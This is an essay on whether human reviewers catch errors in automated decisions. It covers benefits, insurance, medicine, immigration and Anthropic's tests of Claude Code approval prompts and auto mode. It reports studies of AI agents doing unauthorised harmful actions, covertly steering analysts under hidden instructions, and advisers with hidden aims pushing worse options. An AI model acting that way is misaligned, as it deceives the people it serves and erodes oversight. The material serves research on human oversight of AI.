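Even a well-drafted law can rest on mistaken assumptions about what reviewers do. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that it considers false or too optimistic. The two about the technology are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected and that it will pass unusual cases to a person.

Seven of the assumptions are about people and machines working together. Organisations assume that a recommendation does not affect the reviewer's judgment, and that a decision is not automated if somebody supervises it. They assume that the reviewer has the authority to disagree and the controls to act on it. They expect a person and a machine to do better together than either alone, explanations to improve oversight, and review to make up for a system's defects. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to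 protect the people affected.

Poland's employment service illustrates several of these. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets.

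These cases show how review can fail but not how often it does, because the EDPS chose them as illustrations. Some of its sourcing is also weak. Its account of IBM's cancer treatment software, for example, relies on a blog post. Nor do Poland and Robodebt refute the case for human review, since its defenders can answer that neither gave reviewers the time or freedom to do the job.

The EDPS draws much the same conclusion. It sets out four conditions for reviewers, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system and intentions that fit their role. Organisations therefore need to allow enough time, show staff examples of the system's failures during training, and make sure that nobody suffers for overriding it. Where reviewers lean heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is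 effectively making the decisions and guard against its errors accordingly.

It also proposes outside audits, term limits or rotation for those who supervise, and ways for applicants to report errors. It recommends explainable systems, even though it warns that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. It rejects the use of reviewers to excuse a bad system and argues that systems violating fundamental rights should be prohibited.

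### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Giving reviewers time, information and authority is worthwhile only if they use them well. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and Hallam mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones. That adds 45 errors, so she reduces the agency's wrong decisions only if she catches more than 45 of the model's errors, which means a miss rate below 55 per cent.

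This becomes harder as the model improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and Hallam overturns good ones at the same rate, she will overturn 49 of them. Even if she catches all 20 wrong ones, the agency will end up with more errors than the model made. She would have to be much more selective about when to disagree.

This count treats all errors as equal, which Brandt would dispute. A wrong refusal that makes someone lose their home is worse than several awards to people who narrowly fail to qualify. A reviewer who reliably catches such refusals may be worth having even if she adds more minor mistakes than she prevents serious ones. The case for human review therefore depends on the empirical claim that reviewers with enough time, the relevant evidence and the authority to disagree catch enough serious errors to outweigh the errors they introduce.

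## The case that human review turns into a rubber stamp

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that reviewers can do this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that put a person in charge of an algorithm's output. Some, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others tell officials to use their own discretion or require that their involvement be meaningful.

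Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people can't do what the policies ask, because they don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of a human check makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, so agencies can adopt them without dealing with the faults.

Suppose Brandt's agency tests its model and finds that one refusal in ten is wrong. Ministers would probably not let the model send letters by itself. The agency then promises that a trained employee will approve every refusal, and the ministers agree. If those employees miss 95 per cent of the wrong refusals, those refusals still go out, but everyone believes that somebody has checked them. Green calls this a false sense of security.

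The second flaw depends on what the agency would have done without reviewers. If ministers accepted the model because people would review its recommendations, the review may have done more harm than good. If the agency would have used the model anyway, even a poor reviewer might prevent a few wrong refusals, provided she doesn't overturn too many correct ones.

Green wants to move the main burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. Brandt's agency would have to show, perhaps from a trial with seeded errors, how many wrong refusals reviewers like Hallam catch in the time they get. The problem would then reach people who, unlike Hallam,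 can lower the quota or reject the software. But officials can rubber-stamp a 200-page justification as easily as reviewers can rubber-stamp a case.

### Who gets the blame

Green also argues that oversight policies let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility. One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police had relied on a facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor police work rather than the software.

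Elish (2019) names this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had left out the indicator and that managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged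 pipe.

Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, and she faced possible criminal charges after the car failed.

Hallam has more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments, because she could read the specialist's report on page 31. But if the agency gives her only four minutes for the file, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota, even though her name will appear next to the refusal in the audit log.

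### Divided attention and rare errors

Psychologists call the tendency to monitor an automated process less closely than the same process done by hand "complacency". In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as when a programmer answers email while a coding agent works. They also found that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If they are right, a notice warning reviewers about automation bias will achieve little.

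*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research that found automation bias even when people do a single task, such as looking for cancer on scans. Caseworkers usually read one file at a time, so they may be prone to it too. The paper also reports that the bias tends to be stronger when software recommends a specific action, as it always does in a review queue, than when it only helps with the analysis.

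Rare errors make careful reading seem pointless. Suppose Hallam needs 21 minutes to read a file properly and two to skim it, and a proper reading catches every error. If the model is wrong once in 100 cases, she spends about 32 extra hours to find one mistake that a skim would have missed. If the model improves to one error in 1,000 cases, she spends about 317 extra hours, or about two months of full-time work.

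The agency might decide that sparing one person a wrongful refusal is worth two months of work. But Hallam sees only a long run of careful readings that changed nothing and left her behind her colleagues. If she does catch the mistake, Brandt won't thank her, because he will never know that the model recommended refusing him.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, makes a similar point about people who approve AI agents' actions. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that he said such review "isn't necessarily the gold standard". In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) recounts Brandwine's comparison with an emergency room full of beeping machines, where new staff run to every alarm but stop responding after enough false ones. This is an executive's opinion rather than a measurement, and Hembree notes that Amazon would sell more AI agents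 if customers didn't have to approve every step.

### Volume targets at Cigna

An employer can make careful reading even less attractive by counting only how many cases people finish. An investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, describes an extreme case at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX software compared each test or treatment with a list of those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. The software used a fixed list rather than a model that learns from data, but the process was otherwise much like a review queue.

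Cigna's doctors could sign denials in batches without opening any patient's file. One said it took ten seconds to do fifty. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every month the company sent them a scorecard of the cases they had handled.

Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would never have been discovered. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

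Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The company declined to answer further questions.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so any accuracy the denials had came from the list and not from the doctors who signed them. The documents don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and a well-made list might be right most of the time.

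### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

The design of a form can also push reviewers towards approval. The UK Home Office's "Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases" (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action, including removal from the country. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

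Suppose an official doubts the software's recommendation in ten cases a day and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all ten takes 50 minutes of writing, while accepting them takes none. An official with a backlog and a target will be tempted to accept the recommendations despite those doubts.

The government has responded that the tool makes work more efficient by setting priorities and that a human remains responsible for each decision, according to *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say* (Booth, 2024). In August 2025, Privacy International (2025) complained to the UK's data protection regulator about IPIC and a second tool, arguing that migrants appeared to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review.

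The documents show that the form favours acceptance, but not how often officials accept a wrong recommendation. Asking officials why they rejected a recommendation is sensible, because it discourages careless rejections and can show developers where a model fails. The Home Office could keep these benefits without favouring acceptance if it also asked for reasons when officials accept.

### Weak and strong automation bias

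Reviewers can rubber-stamp recommendations for reasons other than automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, and that exclusion would probably apply to Cigna's doctors if their targets left them no time to read. They also distinguish automation bias from self-protection. In a survey they cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think software that predicts reoffending was particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk.

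Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias in people who could have checked. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the reviewer has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

Hallam shows weak automation bias if she reads the model's summary of Brandt's file and approves the refusal without looking further. Her bias is strong if she reads the specialist's report on page 31, concludes that a man who can't sit for more than twenty minutes can't do a desk job, and still approves the refusal because the model has processed thousands of such files and must know better. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as an unjustified surrender of her own judgment. A link to page 31 on the approval screen might help with the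 weak form but would do nothing about the strong one.

Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

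A sceptic could object that following the machine may be rational. If Hallam is unsure and the model is right nine times in ten, deferring is often the best she can do. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that her trust is excessive if it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however unsure she is. They describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy but isn't confident. The officer knows that the scoring software has little data on such applicants, yet accepts its high-risk label because the software has usually been right.

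The example works because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the software in this case. Hallam also has one if the model's summary omits the specialist's report. Without such a reason, a wrong approval may just be bad luck, and it would be unfair to call it bias only because of how the case turned out.

Jovchevski and colleagues also cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which mistakenly fired on a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed some of its displays were wrong.

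It is disputed whether over-reliance on AI contributed to a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that in press reports, US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system used in the war, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

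### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for permission before it runs a command that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts.

An approval rate is 100 per cent minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer approves 970. The 30 she rejects may be the 30 wrong ones, which gives her a miss rate of zero. They may also be 30 correct ones, in which case she has missed every error. If she picked 30 at random, she would catch about one wrong recommendation on average.

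Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. It compares the prompts with plans, in which Claude describes how it intends to do a task and asks for approval before starting. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so they are evidently willing to disagree with Claude when the question interests them. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they catch more mistakes in plans than in commands.

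Some 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

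### The test with planted commands

To measure the miss rate, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

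They rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, which uses a separate model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of the table is calculated from that.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
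| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed only what the automated check let through, they would have stopped 6 of the 116 remaining commands, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They might have done better in practice, because they would have had fewer prompts to read.

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with attention wearing out. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain what determined when the command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, some of the decline may be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

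The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer with access to a company's customer database might read more carefully. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than the experiment's one per session, which would make people less watchful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it benefits when customers let Claude work for hours without stopping.

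The comparison also leaves out false alarms. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, suggests that they are rare. The version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user had not authorised.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, Claude had done serious damage that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be working on different kinds of tasks.

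These limits make it unwise to apply the 13.6 per cent figure to other kinds of review, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The sceptics have good evidence that people stop checking short, repetitive prompts that are nearly always harmless. Hallam's job is different because she has a whole file to read and is trained to judge it.

### What the sceptics would do instead

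Anthropic addresses this by having software do the routine checking. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually. The user then gets a few questions about actions the software has already flagged.

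Amazon's alternative, as Hembree describes it, combines automated checks, narrow permissions for each agent, complete logs and a named person responsible for whatever the agent does. That person could also become a moral crumple zone, since they take the blame for actions they never saw. But they decide what the agent may do, which gives them more control than someone who only approves its requests.

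A benefits agency could not copy this directly. Dangerous commands are often recognisable because they do things like delete files or send data to an outside address, but a wrong refusal of benefits can look exactly like a right one. A second model might pick out the report on page 31, but it wouldn't have the information that a clinic's receptionist ticks "fit for light duties" by default. In the EU, Article 22 would also be an obstacle.

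Abulibdeh et al. (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors are poorly prepared to oversee it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants hospitals to give doctors clear and limited roles for now. In the long run, developers would test medical AI for use with little supervision, and experts would check random samples of its work.

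The EDPS warns that errors may already have done harm by the time spot checks find them. But spot checks can reveal problems that are invisible in a single case. Price describes software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. An auditor comparing hospitals could quickly find this flaw, which a doctor looking at one X-ray would be unlikely to notice.

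Another option is to ask reviewers for fewer approvals and give them more time for each. Suppose 400 of the agency's 1,000 recommendations are refusals. If it let the awards go out with only spot checks, the 350 hours it now spends on review would allow 52 minutes for each refusal instead of 21. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, and the agency would have to decide how many such mistakes it could accept.

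Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In an earlier post, it also warned that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of such changes. Testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands. But an engineer who knows the system and is approving a single change that could take down the whole service has far more reason to read it than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of the day. The experiment did not include anyone in that position, so it doesn't show how many dangerous changes such an engineer would catch.

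## Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Anthropic's testers were approving commands for projects that were not their own. Other researchers have tested doctors, teachers and analysts on tasks from their own fields, where they should be more likely to notice a mistake.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment with the simulated aircraft in 1999, before today's AI. The students who took part followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, but they were not pilots, and professionals might be harder to mislead.

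### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

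The shares of correct ratings come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis. The last column is an estimate, based on those shares, of how many of the 40 images a typical reader got wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors in 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15 |
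| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11 to 12 |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have made 12 errors. The inexperienced readers made more than that, and the very experienced ones made about as many. Wrong suggestions misled all of them, but the readers also rated about a fifth of the images incorrectly when the suggestion was correct.

The experiment compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The simulated product was wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in routine screening.

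A smaller study that Sánchez describes did include reading without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. With the prompts, the readers made errors of omission, missing many cancers they would have caught alone. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so these figures don't reflect ordinary screening either.

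### Doctors with training in AI

Radiologists might do better if they knew more about how AI fails. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of them got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases.

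In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with altered suggestions scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, and in Sánchez's account of that version, the main result is still that erroneous suggestions made the physicians' reasoning less accurate.

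These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw the same kind of advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases in the group given some altered suggestions and 90.5 per cent in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the first group got about 62 per cent of those right, so they did not copy the wrong answer every time. Some may never have seen it, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

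The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

### Teachers and harsh grades

A reviewer may miss an error in a diagnosis because it is hard to find. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which the error was easy to see. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, with a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that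 an AI had.

A teacher who left a 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. In the harsh version, teachers' final grades were on average about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had graded the work, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. The difference between these averages is about 14 per cent. The widely reported 22 per cent comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

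The size of both gaps matters more here than the AI label. The teachers could have found the fair grade by counting correct answers, yet on average they removed only about half of the error, whoever they thought had made it. Some may have had their own reasons to grade differently, but the result still suggests that pointing out an error to a reviewer does not guarantee a full correction.

The teachers corrected harsh errors less when they believed the errors came from an AI. Brandt's wrong refusal is a harsh error, so if caseworkers behave like these teachers, they would be less likely to correct it when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague. Megalokonomou explains in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed. In the harsh version, teachers who rated the AI's ability highly did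 correct it less, but teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a grade, so some teachers may have been justifying their choice.

### Learning from results

A reviewer who is too trusting at first might become more careful after seeing how cases turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

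| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness, as judged for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness, as judged for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
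| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from almost half of the patients with the wrong label. In the second, they also concluded that a useless drug worked.

Physicians who followed the classification saw less of the evidence against it, because judging a drug requires comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. A lack of untreated patients doesn't explain the physicians' errors about the "less sensitive" patients in the second experiment, where about 11 got the drug, 19 did not, and the same share of both groups recovered.

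Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to medical practice. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, and had no reason to think the system was untested. The effect may not be specific to AI, because members of the public had made the same mistakes in the team's earlier experiments, which did not attribute the labels to an AI.

A benefits reviewer gets much less feedback than these physicians. Hallam never learns what would have happened if she had decided the other way, and she finds out that a refusal was wrong only if the applicant appeals and somebody tells her the result. She may not learn which recommendations to doubt, even after years in such a job.

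### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

The tasks in all of these experiments had a right answer, which many professional decisions lack. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial from October 2026 by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, looked at how AI affects such decisions. It recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Joren and Tamkin work for Anthropic, and Herdagdelen was in its fellowship programme.

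The analysts had to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice service and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 per cent. Each analyst worked with Claude Code on the kind of data a real cooperative might have, and submitted an estimate, its margin of error and a recommendation.

The work included four choices of method as well as the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

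| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield for each unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

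A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, falsify nothing, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI website, reports that none of the analysts suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

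The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the decisions about method. The coin flip would have matched their own preference about half the time, so the agent probably changed about 36 of every 100 choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the result as a difference of 72 percentage points. Analysts picked a given option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and, on average, 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative.

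In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change, and in 39 per cent of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even when analysts had already taken a side, they switched 60 per cent of the time if the agent disagreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, adds that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

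The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it. If the agent had no influence, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.069), which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the estimate is imprecise and an effect of this size is still quite possible.

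The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. If the advice service persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare may rise while yield per dollar spent does not, so the choice of measure can decide whether the service passes the board's test. In an additional analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation from only the four coin flips about method, and were right 82 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

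### What the analysts remembered

Afterwards, most analysts recalled their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

They may have been sincere. An analyst who finds an argument convincing can give it as a reason, and few people remember where they first heard every argument. The Transmitter describes a similar result without AI. Researchers gave estate agents and students manipulated asking prices, which influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted the influence, but most agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

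This is a problem when written reasons are used as evidence of independent review. Hallam may explain in her own words why Brandt can do seated work without realizing that she took the argument from the model's summary. A court may still reasonably take her explanation as a sign that she thought about his case.

### Influence without error

An analyst who followed the agent in this trial did not make a mistake, because yield per hectare is a reasonable measure even if a coin flip determined that the agent would recommend it. The trial therefore gives no miss rate for the analysts, and the 86 per cent should not be compared with the rates at which radiologists or students followed wrong advice. Letting the agent choose between two good options may even be sensible if the choice doesn't matter.

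The choice of method mattered here because it could determine whether the cooperative kept or ended the service. The board was paying for an expert's judgment, but a coin flip settled most of the questions of method. In ordinary use there is no coin flip, but the agent still favours some options. KIberblick reports that without instructions to favour anything, the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Analysts using it would therefore tend to get the same advice.

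Something similar can happen to Brandt if the rules leave room for judgment. Suppose they let a caseworker either count his three weeks at a desk as office experience or disregard them. Hallam can then approve either recommendation without breaking a rule. An audit that looks only for wrong decisions would find nothing, even if the model's tendency to recommend one option had decided hundreds of such cases.

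People can also follow an adviser to a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 per cent of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral adviser. The participants were not professional reviewers, but their ratings show that a user's satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of the advice.

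The 50 analysts would not necessarily have written better reports without the agent. According to IT之家, 55 per cent of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes rather than 90. If the two sets of analysts were otherwise similar, the agent prevented many errors but also took over much of the judgment.

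The trial had other limits. It used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had no more than two years' experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Because the agent was told to argue for one side, it rarely explained why an expert might choose the other. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), presents it as a test of whether experts really make the important decisions when they work with an agent. In this setting they mostly did not, but a less one-sided agent might let them make more of these decisions.

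### Evidence that people resist wrong advice

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score, and for some time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

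The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the software, so they were not simply ignoring it. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records.

The study covers real decisions about children, so it is more relevant to a benefits agency than any experiment with invented patients. But it compares those decisions with a corrected score, which can itself be wrong about a family. It shows that the staff resisted a particular fault in the software, but not how often they miss errors the software makes when working as designed.

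Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also found less deference than expected. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; those in the third were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with other information that cast doubt on it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

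This doesn't conflict with the results from radiologists, because the comparison is different. If people follow wrong advice from a machine as often as from a colleague, they give the machine no special deference, but they still let its errors through. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians saw the same incorrect advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. For an agency, the miss rate matters more than whether people would have trusted a human as much.

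In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find what they call selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest this was because they had become more alert to discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Where selective adherence occurs, an average miss rate can hide it. For example, a reviewer who catches half of all wrong refusals might catch 70 per cent of those in one group and 30 per cent of those in another.

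### Too little trust

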